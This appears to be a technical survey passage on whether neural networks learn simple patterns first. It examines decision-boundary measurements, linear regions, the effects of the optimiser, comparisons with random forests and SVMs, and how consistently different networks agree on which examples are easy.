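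Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the falling distance between the images and the decision boundary, and found evidence against both. The first was overfitting, which would normally make test accuracy worse, but the distance fell while test accuracy was still improving. The second was that the networks were too small to be accurate while keeping the boundary far from the data. But the same architectures maintained the distance under adversarial training, in which the researchers replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial examples. On MNIST the distance even grew slightly, to nearly twice that under ordinary training. A network can therefore learn to classify these images without its boundary moving closer to them, so the distance is a doubtful measure of how complex the learned patterns are.

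Part of the decline comes from how a network corrects its mistakes. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training moves the boundary towards them until it passes them. Each newly corrected image is then just on the right side of the boundary, which lowers the average distance for the correctly classified group. Mickisch and colleagues found that correctly classified images also got closer to the boundary in general.

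### Linear regions

In a network whose units replace negative results with zero, the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive result. The network therefore divides the input space into linear regions, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. The decision boundary is distinct from these creases. It can bend only where it meets one, but it may pass straight through many of them.

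*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reported that the total size of the creases and the distance from inputs to the nearest crease both stayed roughly constant throughout training on MNIST.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked at the neighbourhoods of data points and trained for much longer. They typically took 25 random perpendicular directions around each point and moved a small distance both ways along each, which gave 50 nearby points. They then counted the network's units that were on for some of these points and off for others, because each such unit puts a crease near the data point.

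The count typically fell at first, rose until the network had roughly fitted its training set, and then fell again. The late fall occurred in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. In pictures of the input space, the creases gathered along the decision boundary and left large linear regions around the training images, so the network's function became smoother near the data and less smooth near the boundary. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) replicated the late fall near the data.

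So the change reverses, at least near the data, and we can't say whether the function as a whole got simpler without deciding how much weight to give each part of the input space. The late fall resembles what Arpit and colleagues saw in the CSR on training images. Experiments with random labels also fit the idea that memorisation requires extra complexity. When Humayun and colleagues gave a network more randomly labelled digits, the rise lasted longer and the final fall came later. Adding more correctly labelled digits made the fall come sooner.

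There are two reasons not to treat this sequence as a general law. First, it changes with batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks that rescales each unit's input using statistics from the current batch. Humayun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. When they added it to a convolutional network, the initial fall disappeared and the final fall weakened. In a larger network trained on ImageNet with batch normalisation, the count kept rising. Second, they have no theory of why the creases move so late.

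The other reason is a conflict with the distance measurements. Humayun and colleagues found that networks became much more accurate on adversarial examples late in training. For one network on CIFAR-10, this began after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy on adversarial examples was almost as high as its ordinary test accuracy. That suggests the boundary was moving away from the images, while Mickisch and colleagues found that it moved closer to them. The length of training may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different datasets and architectures, and nobody seems to have run both measurements on the same network.

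Counting linear regions also treats every crease between regions the same, whether the function turns sharply there or hardly at all. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that the density of regions grows steadily with network size, and concluded that density is not a suitable proxy for the complexity of a trained network. This is mainly a problem when comparing networks of different sizes, but one network could also gain many slight creases during training without its function changing much.

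Qi, Wei and colleagues (*Expressivity Saturation*, 2026) counted every linear region in a bounded area instead of sampling, which removed one source of error. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on random points in a square, each with a random label. The averages over five random starts were as follows.

| Number of points | Before training | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
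|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

With 500 points, the count dipped and then almost quadrupled, as we'd expect if a network adds detail as it memorises. With 10,000 points, it collapsed, and the network formed no effective decision boundary. Such a network has only a little over 2,200 weights, so it probably couldn't memorise that many random labels. The hardest task therefore produced the simplest function because the network failed at it. A low count early in training could likewise mean either that the network has learned a simple pattern or that it hasn't yet learned much.

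Qi and colleagues also drew the boundary at several stages of training for a task with a real pattern, two interleaved crescents of points. The boundary gradually took on the shape of the crescents. Of these experiments, this one most clearly shows the boundary growing from simple to complex, but it used two-dimensional data and a network with only 48 hidden units.

### How the optimiser shapes the boundary

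All these results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so a weight with small but consistent gradients can change about as fast as one with large gradients.

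Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied decision boundaries in *The Rich and the Simple*. In one version of their task, the positive class has two clusters of points, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative class has one, centred at (−0.375, 0). The vertical line *x*₁ = 0 separates most of the points, but the boundary that makes the fewest errors is close to the wedge *x*₁ = −|*x*₂|/2, which bends around the negative cluster.

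They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units for 20,000 epochs and drew its boundary at several stages. Gradient descent produced the straight line, while Adam produced a wedge that was closer to the best possible boundary.

We can see why from a single hidden unit whose output counts towards the positive class and whose weights initially point to the right and slightly upwards. Both positive clusters pull it to the right. One also pulls it up and the other down, so the vertical pulls nearly cancel and leave a small upward pull. Under gradient descent, the larger pull to the right turns the unit until it is horizontal. Without running averages, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves the unit up and to the right equally, and the unit ends up pointing diagonally. Similar units that start pointing slightly downwards end up on the other diagonal.

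Units that count towards the negative class behave differently. Their vertical pull changes sign at every step, so under this form of Adam they end up pointing straight left. In a very wide network, about a quarter of the units point up and to the right, a quarter down and to the right, and half to the left. Take a point slightly to the left of the centre and well above it. The upward units contribute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/4 to its score, the leftward units contribute *x*₁/2, and the rest are off. The total is proportional to

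3*x*₁ + *x*₂,

which is zero at *x*₁ = −*x*₂/3. With its mirror image below, this gives the boundary *x*₁ = −|*x*₂|/3. It bends less than the best boundary but in the right direction.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps turns every unit horizontal, and that the sign-only version of Adam sends units in these three directions. The proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed output layer, round clusters and a simplified loss function. Another theorem shows that the wedge makes fewer errors than the line, but it applies to clusters that aren't round, so it covers a slightly different case. They also analyse Adam with long running averages, on clusters shrunk to single points. In that setting, gradient descent also bends the boundary a little, but Adam bends it more.

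According to the theorem, a network trained with gradient descent learns a simple boundary and never learns the better one, even in the limit of endless training. This is simplicity bias, but it doesn't fit the second half of the simple-first claim, that networks go on to learn more complex patterns. With 5,000 training points and a standard loss function, however, Adam's test accuracy on this task was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

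The difference was larger on data with a spurious correlation, where a simple feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues put a coloured patch in the corner of MNIST images, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, then swapped the colours in the test data. In another dataset, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit matches the label 95% of the time, and the photograph always does. They also used strings of 50 inputs, each +1 or −1. One input usually agrees with the label, and a complicated rule involving eight others always gives the correct label.

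| Data and measurement | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patches: test accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits with swapped patches: agreement with a linear classifier | 95.5% | 84% |
| Digit above photograph: accuracy on the worst group | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit above photograph: the same, after retraining only the last layer | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| Strings of 50 inputs: test accuracy | 89.58% | 97.87% |

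For the images with a digit above a photograph, the worst group is the combination of digit and photograph that the network classifies least accurately. Adam's 14% accuracy is better than SGD's 1% but still far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both networks mostly relied on the digit. SGD's accuracy rose to 71% after the researchers retrained only the last layer, on data where digit and photograph disagreed as often as they agreed. The earlier layers must have contained a good deal of information about cars and trucks that the network didn't use in its predictions, so a simple decision boundary doesn't imply that the network has learned only simple features.

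Vasudeva and colleagues measure the complexity of the boundary by how often the network agrees with a linear classifier. This measure also has limits, because a network can agree with a linear classifier on most test images and still have a complicated boundary elsewhere. But their result is in the same direction as in the Gaussian task. Adam also did better on the worst group in four established benchmarks, two of photographs and two of text, after the researchers tuned the settings of both optimisers.

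*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* is compatible with this finding, even though it reported that SGD, Adam and other optimisers tend to reach the functions that are probable under random sampling, with only secondary differences between them. In that paper, two networks have the same function if they give the same labels to about 100 test images of the same kind as the training images. An accuracy gap of 0.32 points is about a third of an image in 100, so the line and the wedge would often have counted as the same function. Vasudeva and colleagues found their large differences by changing the test data, which reveals parts of the boundary that ordinary test images rarely reach.

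Adam gives more complex functions than SGD on some measures but not on all. When Qi and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 randomly labelled points, it had 452 linear regions after 10,000 epochs with Adam and 962 with SGD. This doesn't refute the Gaussian result, because the task has no pattern to discover and the measure is different.

### The boundary in all its dimensions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured both the distance to the decision boundary and its curvature in the full input space. They studied networks only after training, mainly two residual networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest change that alters the predicted class, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also sampled random directions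 in between and calculated how strongly the boundary curves at the points they found.

The boundary was close in many directions. A change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions made an ordinarily trained network misclassify every test image. Such a change, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, alters each number by about two grey levels out of 255. After adversarial training, the network still classified 65% of the images correctly when the same change was made in even the most vulnerable direction.

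Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. Distance and curvature depended much more on whether the network was trained adversarially than on its architecture or its accuracy on test images. Two networks can therefore classify photographs about equally well with boundaries of quite different shapes, so we can't infer, as Guan and Loew did, that a network with good test accuracy has a simple boundary. Paiton and colleagues compared only two architectures from the same family, though, and didn't compare SGD with Adam.

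Two-dimensional pictures of a decision boundary can mislead. Projections flatten all the dimensions onto a plane, so points that are far apart can land in the same place, and a boundary that looks tangled may not be. Slices show the network's predictions on a flat plane through the input space. They preserve distances within that plane, but what they show depends on which plane the researcher chooses. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves much more in the directions where it is closest than in random directions. A slice in random directions can therefore show a nearly straight, distant boundary around an image even when a tiny step in another direction would change the network's prediction.

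The pictures of the wedge and the crescents don't have this problem, because their inputs have only two dimensions and each picture shows the whole boundary. The problem does affect the pictures of creases gathering along the boundary, which Humayun and colleagues drew on planes through three training images. Those pictures show what happened between the images but not in the directions where the boundary was nearest.

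## Comparison with random forests and support vector machines

Measurements of the decision boundary can show opposite trends depending on where in the input space researchers look. Mangalam and Prabhu instead trained a shallow model to completion, then trained a deep network and checked after every step which test examples it classified correctly. They reasoned that if the network learns simple patterns first, it should start by correctly classifying the examples that the shallow model gets right.

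Mangalam and Prabhu presented the work as a spotlight talk at a 2019 workshop on deep learning phenomena. They also asked whether easiness is a property of the example itself, so that the same examples are easy for models built in very different ways.

### Sorting the test examples

The deep networks in the experiments were a two-layer convolutional network for MNIST, the 121-layer convolutional network DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10, and the 101-layer ResNet-101 for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories. The shallow models were a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel and a random forest with early stopping.

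After each training step, Mangalam and Prabhu sorted the test examples into four groups and counted the examples in each. Suppose the forest gets 500 of 1,000 test photographs right. At some point in training, the counts might be as follows.

| | Forest wrong | Forest right |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | *T*₀₀ = 400 | *T*₀₁ = 200 |
| Network right | *T*₁₀ = 100 | *T*₁₁ = 300 |

From these counts they computed the network's accuracy on the examples the shallow model gets right, *R*₊, and its accuracy on the rest, *R*₋:

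*R*₊ = *T*₁₁ / (*T*₁₁ + *T*₀₁) and *R*₋ = *T*₁₀ / (*T*₁₀ + *T*₀₀).

Here *R*₊ is 300/500, or 60%, and *R*₋ is 100/500, or 20%, so their ratio is 3. If the network's successes were independent of the forest's, we would expect the network to get 40% right in both groups, and the ratio would be 1. The ratio would also be near 1 if we replaced the forest with a null model, which has the same accuracy but randomly placed errors.

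In every combination of dataset, network and shallow model, the ratio started at 1, rose quickly to a sharp peak and then fell slowly. Sometimes it peaked within a fifth of an epoch. On CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 that is fewer than 10,000 training photographs, so the network had not yet seen most of the training set and could not have memorised it. The ratio never returned to 1, so even after hundreds of epochs the networks were more accurate on the examples that the shallow model got right than on those it got wrong.

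### Different speeds or separate phases

Mangalam and Prabhu discussed two other shapes the curve could have had. If it had stayed near 1, the shallow model's successes would have been irrelevant to the network's. If it had risen steadily to its final value without a peak, the shallow-learnable examples would have been easier for the network, but it would have learned both groups concurrently. They took the peak as evidence against concurrent learning.

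But a peak can appear even when the network learns both groups from the first step. Suppose its accuracy at time *t* is 1 − 0.9e^(−*t*) on one group and 1 − 0.9e^(−0.2*t*) on the other. Both accuracies start at 10%, chance level for ten classes, and rise continuously towards 100%, but the network learns the first group five times as fast.

| Time | Accuracy on fast group | Accuracy on slow group | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates (slow to fast) |
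|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 45.4% | 18.6% | 2.45 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 66.9% | 26.3% | 2.54 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 87.8% | 39.7% | 2.21 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 66.9% | 1.49 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 87.8% | 1.14 | 2,981 |

The ratio of accuracies rises to about 2.56 shortly before *t* = 1 and then falls slowly, much as in the experiments. In this example it eventually returns to 1, but it would settle at 1.25 if accuracy on the slow group levelled off at 80%. The ratio falls after the peak because accuracy on the fast group has less room to grow, not because of any special change in the network. The comparison of error rates in the last column has no peak.

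The peak does rule out one kind of concurrent learning, in which the network learns both groups at the same rate but reaches a lower final accuracy on one. For example, if accuracy is 1 − 0.9e^(−*t*) on one group and 0.5 − 0.4e^(−*t*) on the other, the ratio rises steadily from 1 to 2 without peaking. Mangalam and Prabhu were right that this didn't happen. Their result supports a weaker version of "first", in which the network improves faster on shallow-learnable examples, so they make up an unusually large share of its early successes.

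The height and timing of the peak also depend on the number of classes. With 100 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 1%. If both groups start there and keep the same two speeds, the peak rises to about 3.9 and comes at *t* = 0.3, almost three times as early. A very early peak therefore arises partly because a small gain is large relative to a starting accuracy near zero.

*R*₋ on its own would be a better test for separate phases. If the network learned the shallow-learnable examples before starting on the others, *R*₋ would stay near chance while *R*₊ rose. With ten classes, the ratio could then approach 10 before it fell. In Mangalam and Prabhu's schematic diagram of their results, the network has learned many of the shallow-learnable examples and a few of the others by step 10. This fits the network learning both groups at once, at different speeds, better than it fits separate phases.

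The ratio could also exceed 1 early on because the network predicts some classes more often than others. Suppose the 1,000 photographs include 100 ships, and the forest gets 65 of the ships right but only half of all the photographs. A network that always answers "ship" is right on 65 of the 500 photographs the forest gets right and 35 of the 500 it gets wrong. The ratio is 1.86, although the network can't tell any two photographs apart. If it always answered "cat", and cats were hard for the forest, the ratio would be below 1. Because this effect can raise or lower the ratio, it probably doesn't explain a peak in every combination, but it could change the height of a peak that comes after only a few steps. Computing the ratio separately for each class and then averaging would remove the effect.

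### Easy and hard groups trained together

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ran an experiment that lets us follow both groups directly. They chose two pairs from the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, one that a network separates easily (flowers and aquatic mammals) and one that it separates poorly (medium-sized mammals and carnivores). They then combined the pairs into one task with two labels, each covering one category from each pair, and trained an 18-layer residual network on it ten times.

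Accuracy on the training photographs rose much faster for the easy pair, but eventually reached 100% for both. On test photographs, the gap between the groups peaked after a few steps, then shrank slightly and levelled off. Bell and Sagun saw a similar early peak with pictures of clothing and with handwritten letters. They plotted the difference in accuracy rather than the ratio, so the early peak doesn't depend on dividing by an accuracy close to chance. They describe the hard group as learned more slowly, so their experiment supports the explanation based on different learning speeds.

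They also trained networks on each group separately, which shows how much of the gap comes from learning the groups together. Across 30 tasks of this kind, the 18-layer network's gap after joint training averaged 1.19 times what separate training would predict. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the ratio was 0.84. So a network's performance on a hard group can depend on which other examples it trains on, and the size of this effect depends on the network. Some of the lasting difference between *R*₊ and *R*₋ could have the same cause.

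How fast a network learns an example also depends on the training method. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared ordinary training with training a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights. They found that this choice affects how training progresses on examples of different difficulty, so we should be wary of treating an example's learning speed as a fixed property.

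Another possibility, besides different speeds and separate phases, is that a network gets worse at the hard examples before it gets better. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) points to signs of this in an earlier study that grouped examples by how often networks classify them correctly without having trained on them. Accuracy on the examples with low rates of correct classification fell during the first epochs of training.

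Carbonnelle found something similar in artificial data, in an experiment that closely resembles a comparison with a shallow model. Each input had 500 numbers and came from one of 30 clusters, 15 in each of two classes. Each cluster's centre had five numbers set to 1 and the rest to 0, and no two centres had a 1 in the same position. Carbonnelle then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every number in each input. He called an example difficult if it resembled the sum of the other class's centres more than the sum of its own. A linear classifier using those two sums would get these examples wrong.

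The difference between the two resemblances averages 5. Each sum covers 75 of the 500 numbers, so the noise in the difference has a variance of 150 × 0.4² = 24 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. The difference is therefore negative for about 15% of the examples.

The network learned the easy examples first, and its total loss on the difficult ones rose during the first few steps. We'd expect this if the network starts out behaving somewhat like a linear classifier, because it would then give difficult examples the linear classifier's wrong answers. In Mangalam and Prabhu's terms, *R*₋ would fall below chance. That would be stronger evidence of a simple early function than a peak in the ratio, because slow learning alone doesn't push accuracy below chance.

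### Examples that only the shallow model gets right

Mangalam and Prabhu also looked for test examples that a shallow model classifies correctly and a fully trained deep network does not, even though the network is far more accurate overall. In the abstract, they report such examples in all the datasets they considered and call them "shallow learnable but not deep-learnable". In the slides, however, they report them for every dataset except MNIST, so only the result for the two photograph datasets is secure.

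We would expect a shallow model to get some of the deep network's errors right by luck. Suppose a deep network misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A shallow model that guessed at random would get about 50 of those 500 right. We therefore need to know how many more than 50 a trained shallow model gets right, and whether they are the same examples each time.

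If the slides are right about MNIST, it is more surprising that the shallow model got none of the network's misclassified digits right. Suppose the network misclassified 50 digits. If the shallow model's predictions on them were random, the chance of it getting none right would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A much more likely explanation would be that the same digits are hard for both models, perhaps because the handwriting is ambiguous.

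A count at the end of training also can't establish that photographs are "not deep-learnable." A network with different starting weights, or the same network at an earlier step, might classify some of them correctly. To show that deep networks can't learn an example, one would have to train several and find that they all fail on it while the shallow model reliably succeeds.

These exceptions matter because Mangalam and Prabhu suggested using the shallow model's predictions to split a dataset into easy and hard parts, and using that split to improve training. If a deep network reliably fails on some of the "easy" examples, the shallow model is an imperfect guide to which examples are easy for the network.

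### Why agreement doesn't show a shared method

The peak in the ratio shows that deep networks learn shallow-learnable examples faster. The table of right and wrong answers can't show that early in training the network computes roughly what the forest or the SVM computes, because classifiers can reach the same right answer in different ways. One might identify a frog by the green background and another by the outline of the legs. If most frogs in the dataset have both, the two classifiers will succeed on mostly the same photographs.

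Comparing the models' wrong answers would be more informative. With ten classes there are nine ways to be wrong, so two classifiers that often make the same mistake probably have something in common. Mangalam and Prabhu's *T*₀₀ counts the examples that both models get wrong, regardless of whether they give the same wrong answer.

We can see that the models work differently by scrambling the pixels of every training and test photograph in the same way and then retraining. An RBF SVM uses only the distances between inputs, which scrambling doesn't change, so its predictions stay the same. A random forest doesn't use the arrangement of the pixels either. But a convolutional network applies its filters to neighbouring pixels, so scrambling removes information it relies on.

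Other changes to the inputs affect the SVM and the forest differently. Rotating the input space, so that each new feature is a mixture of the old ones, preserves distances but changes how a threshold on a single feature can split the data. As Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux explain in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), a rotation makes no difference to an ordinary fully connected network. Stretching a feature, for example by squaring every softness value, changes the distances between mangoes but not their order, so a tree can still split them into the same groups. *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (2026) notes that tree models are unaffected by any change that preserves the order of a feature's values, while neural networks often need their inputs on a standard scale.

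| Change to all inputs, followed by retraining | RBF SVM | Random forest | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble the pixels in a fixed order | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes predictions |
| Rotate the input space | No effect | Changes predictions | No effect | Changes predictions |
| Stretch each feature, keeping its order | Changes predictions | No effect | Changes predictions | Changes predictions |

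"No effect" here means no effect beyond the randomness of training. Unlike both shallow models, a convolutional network, the kind Mangalam and Prabhu trained, is sensitive to how pixels are arranged. Scrambling the pixels of CIFAR-10 would leave the set of photographs that the shallow models can learn essentially unchanged, but DenseNet-121 would have to learn those photographs in a different way.

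Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines can agree on which examples are easy because some examples are typical of their class. An RBF SVM tends to classify a photograph correctly if many similar training photographs have the same label. In a forest, such a photograph tends to pass the same threshold tests as others of its class. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* proposes that easy examples for a network are those whose gradients align with the gradients of many others. If so, training on similar photographs would also help a network classify this one. The agreement would then come from the data, and the pattern the photographs share wouldn't have to be simple.

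The same paper points out that an example's difficulty also depends on the network's starting weights. Researchers had constructed starting weights that make examples much harder to learn than random weights do. The forest's answers are the same whichever weights the network starts from, so they can't determine the order in which it learns examples without some assumption about those weights.

### Ranking class pairs by difficulty

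Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that deep networks of different architectures start by learning the same examples. Bell and Sagun tested how similar difficulty is for an SVM and for deep networks, but they compared pairs of classes after training instead of following individual examples.

The 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100 form 190 pairs. For each pair, Bell and Sagun measured how accurately a model told the two categories apart, and repeated this over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Their models included an RBF SVM, two fully connected networks and several convolutional networks. They also trained single-layer classifiers on the features of two large networks that other researchers had trained on bigger image collections.

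They compared the models' difficulty rankings with Kendall's τ. To compute it, we take every two items in the ranking and check whether both models put them in the same order:

τ = (number in the same order − number in opposite orders) / total number.

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A value of 0.5 means the models agree on the order three times out of four.

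τ was positive for every two models, so difficulty depends partly on the data. It was high between the three-layer fully connected network and LeNet. Between the SVM and the classifier that used features from RegNet, a network trained on a billion Instagram images, it was much lower. This weak agreement shows that difficulty also depends heavily on the model, but it isn't quite the comparison that Mangalam and Prabhu made. RegNet had learned from vastly more images than the SVM, so the difference in training data may matter as much as the difference in method.

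Bell and Sagun also tried to predict difficulty without training a model, using the distance between the average images of two categories. This distance explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.058). For many pairs, such as outdoor scenes and outdoor things, a larger distance even went with lower accuracy. The measure is crude, and a better one might predict difficulty better, but the result is a reason to doubt that we can tell which examples are simple from the data alone.

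### Whether forests are a good yardstick of simplicity

If we want to use a shallow model to measure simplicity, the functions it learns easily should be simple in the sense we care about. Linear classifiers meet this condition if "simple" means close to linear. Random forests don't, because their trees split on one feature at a time.

Which of two rules is simpler can depend on whether a tree or a linear classifier has to represent them. The boundary of the rule "good if softness exceeds colour" is a diagonal line, which a linear classifier can draw exactly. A tree has to approximate the line with steps. If it divides the square into *n* vertical strips and uses the best softness threshold in each, it gets 1/(4*n*) of the square wrong, so it needs 25 strips to reduce the error to 1%. For the rule "brown and soft, or green and hard", a tree needs only three threshold tests, while a linear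 classifier can get at most three of the four clumps of mangoes right.

A forest also can't be used to measure simplicity in the sense of low frequency. Suppose the label flips at softness values of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The flips are close together, so the rule has a high frequency. Stretching the softness scale until the flips are at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 makes the frequency much lower. A network with a bias towards low frequencies should then learn the rule more easily, but a tree still needs three thresholds.

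The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from tabular data, where each column is a different kind of quantity, such as age or weight. Grinsztajn and colleagues compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 tabular datasets, trying about 400 combinations of settings for each model and dataset. With training sets of up to 10,000 examples, the tree-based models did better no matter how many combinations the researchers tried. To find out why, the researchers changed the data in ways that affected one kind of model more than the other.

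In one experiment, researchers removed fine, irregular detail from the training labels by replacing each label with an average of those around it, weighted towards the nearest examples. A little of this smoothing made the tree-based models clearly less accurate but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the trees had been using detail that the networks hadn't learned. The researchers used only the five most important features of each dataset, since smoothing is difficult with many features.

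They also drew the decision boundaries of a random forest and a fully connected network on two features of an electricity dataset. The forest fitted every training example and got 85% of the test examples right, compared with 80% for the network. It had learned irregular changes along the date feature that the network missed. So a forest can get an example right by learning an intricate pattern that also holds for new data.

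Two further experiments concern which features a model uses. Adding columns of random numbers hurt the fully connected networks more than the trees. Randomly rotating the features reversed the original ranking, so that the networks were more accurate than the trees. Forests therefore do well partly because individual columns carry meaning, which has little to do with whether the overall function is simple.

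*TabPFN* (2022) extended these tests and reached a similar view of boosted trees, a method that adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. It says that boosted trees tend to learn irregular patterns, while ordinary networks tend to learn smooth, low-frequency ones. More recent evidence from *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) complicates this. The study compared 13 models on 196 datasets and classed some of the datasets as regular or irregular, according to how much of the function from features to labels is high-frequency. It scored each model's error on a dataset from 0 for the best model to 1 for the worst.

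| Model | Error on regular datasets | Error on irregular datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.573 | 0.388 |
| Fully connected network | 0.395 | 0.497 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.199 | 0.309 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.312 | 0.341 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.406 | 0.366 |

The forest did worse than the fully connected network on regular datasets and better on irregular ones, as Grinsztajn and colleagues' work would predict. Two of the three boosted-tree models had higher scores on irregular datasets, but XGBoost had one of the largest declines of any model, so tree-based models don't all do better on irregular functions. The scores are also relative, so the forest's score may have improved partly because other models did worse.

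The differences in accuracy are often small, too. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets and found a negligible gap between networks and boosted trees on a surprisingly large number of them. The models may still have learned different functions, since two models can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to photographs. *Interpretable Deep Clustering for Tabular Data* (2023) cites evidence that tabular datasets generally require higher-frequency functions than images do. If so, a forest trained on images has less irregular detail to exploit. A more basic problem is that each feature is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, so moving a frog a few pixels to the left changes many features without changing what the photograph shows. *Learning Tree-Based Models with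 Gradient Descent* (2026) lists images among the data types on which tree-based models have significant limitations.

These limitations could make a forest more useful for Mangalam and Prabhu's purpose. The photographs it classifies correctly are probably those with strong clues at fixed positions, such as blue along the top edge. These clues are simple in an everyday sense, even if the forest combines them in a complicated way. A deep network that learns the same photographs early might be using the same clues, but it might equally be learning shapes, which are easiest to recognise against plain backgrounds.

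Whether an RBF SVM is a better model for comparison depends on γ, which controls how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. Bell and Sagun used γ = 1/3,072. If we rescale the pixels so that each has a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two random photographs is 2 × 3,072 = 6,144. At that distance, a training photograph has e^(−2), or about 14%, of its maximum influence. Each prediction therefore depends on a large part of the training set, which makes the function fairly smooth. If γ were a hundred times larger, the influence at the same distance would be e^(−200) of its maximum, and the SVM would behave much more like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

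Mangalam and Prabhu found the peak with both the SVM and the forest, so it doesn't seem to depend on the kind of function that one shallow model favours. An obvious explanation is that typical, clear photographs are easy for all of these models. To test this, one could take the photographs that only one of the two shallow models gets right and check whether the network learns the SVM's set or the forest's set sooner. If it learned both equally fast, its learning order would give little reason to think that its early function resembles one shallow model more than the other.

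## Whether different learners find the same examples easy

A network might learn one photograph before another because of the photograph itself, the rest of the training set or the network. We can find out which of these matter by changing one at a time. Hacohen and colleagues trained many copies of a network from different random starting weights, then changed the architecture, the data and the kind of learner.

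### Copies of one network

At several points in training, they calculated the share of the *N* copies that classified an example (*x*, *y*) correctly after *e* epochs:

TPa(*x*, *y*) = (number of copies with *f*ᵢ(*x*) = *y*) / *N*.

An example's true-positive agreement is the share of network copies that classify it correctly after a given epoch. Its average over the epochs is the example's accessibility score, which is higher if the copies learn the example earlier. Suppose we check ten copies after epochs 1, 5, 10 and 20, and find that 2, 9, 10 and 10 of them classify a frog correctly. The frog's agreement values are 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1, so its accessibility score is 0.775.

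If the copies learned independently, at 50% accuracy about half of them would be right on any given example, so most agreement values would be close to 0.5. If they learned in the same order, half the examples would have a value of 1 and the rest 0. With 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the values clustered near 0 and 1 within a few epochs, and images moved from near 0 to near 1 as training continued. The copies also tended to give the same wrong answers, so they had probably learned similar functions. Hacohen and colleagues found the same pattern in every real dataset they tried, including one of programming questions, and it persisted when they changed the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

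The order in which networks learn examples doesn't depend on the particular training images either. Researchers split the Fashion-MNIST training set into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained 100 copies of a network on each part. The test images' accessibility scores were almost perfectly correlated between networks trained on different parts. But each part was a random sample of the same clothing pictures, so the same kinds of picture were common in all of them.

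The order in which different networks learn examples partly reflects which classes they learn first. On a dataset of five kinds of small mammal, the networks started out using only some of the labels, so at first only images from two classes reached full agreement. An image can therefore count as easy simply because the networks start by predicting its class.

Averaging over many copies also hides how much single runs differ. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and ranked the photographs by several difficulty scores, such as average loss and the epoch from which the network classified a photograph correctly for the rest of training. When they averaged a score over five runs and then over five others, the median photograph's rank changed by 3% to 10% of the length of the ranking,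 depending on the score. Between 5% and 20% of the photographs switched between the easier and the harder half. A single component accounted for about 85% of the variation in the scores, though, so they mostly measured the same thing.

### Changing the architecture

Hacohen and colleagues correlated accessibility scores between pairs of architectures.

| Networks compared | Training data | Correlation |
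|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and more copies of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| VGG-19 and a smaller version of VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| VGG-19 and a smaller version of VGG | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |

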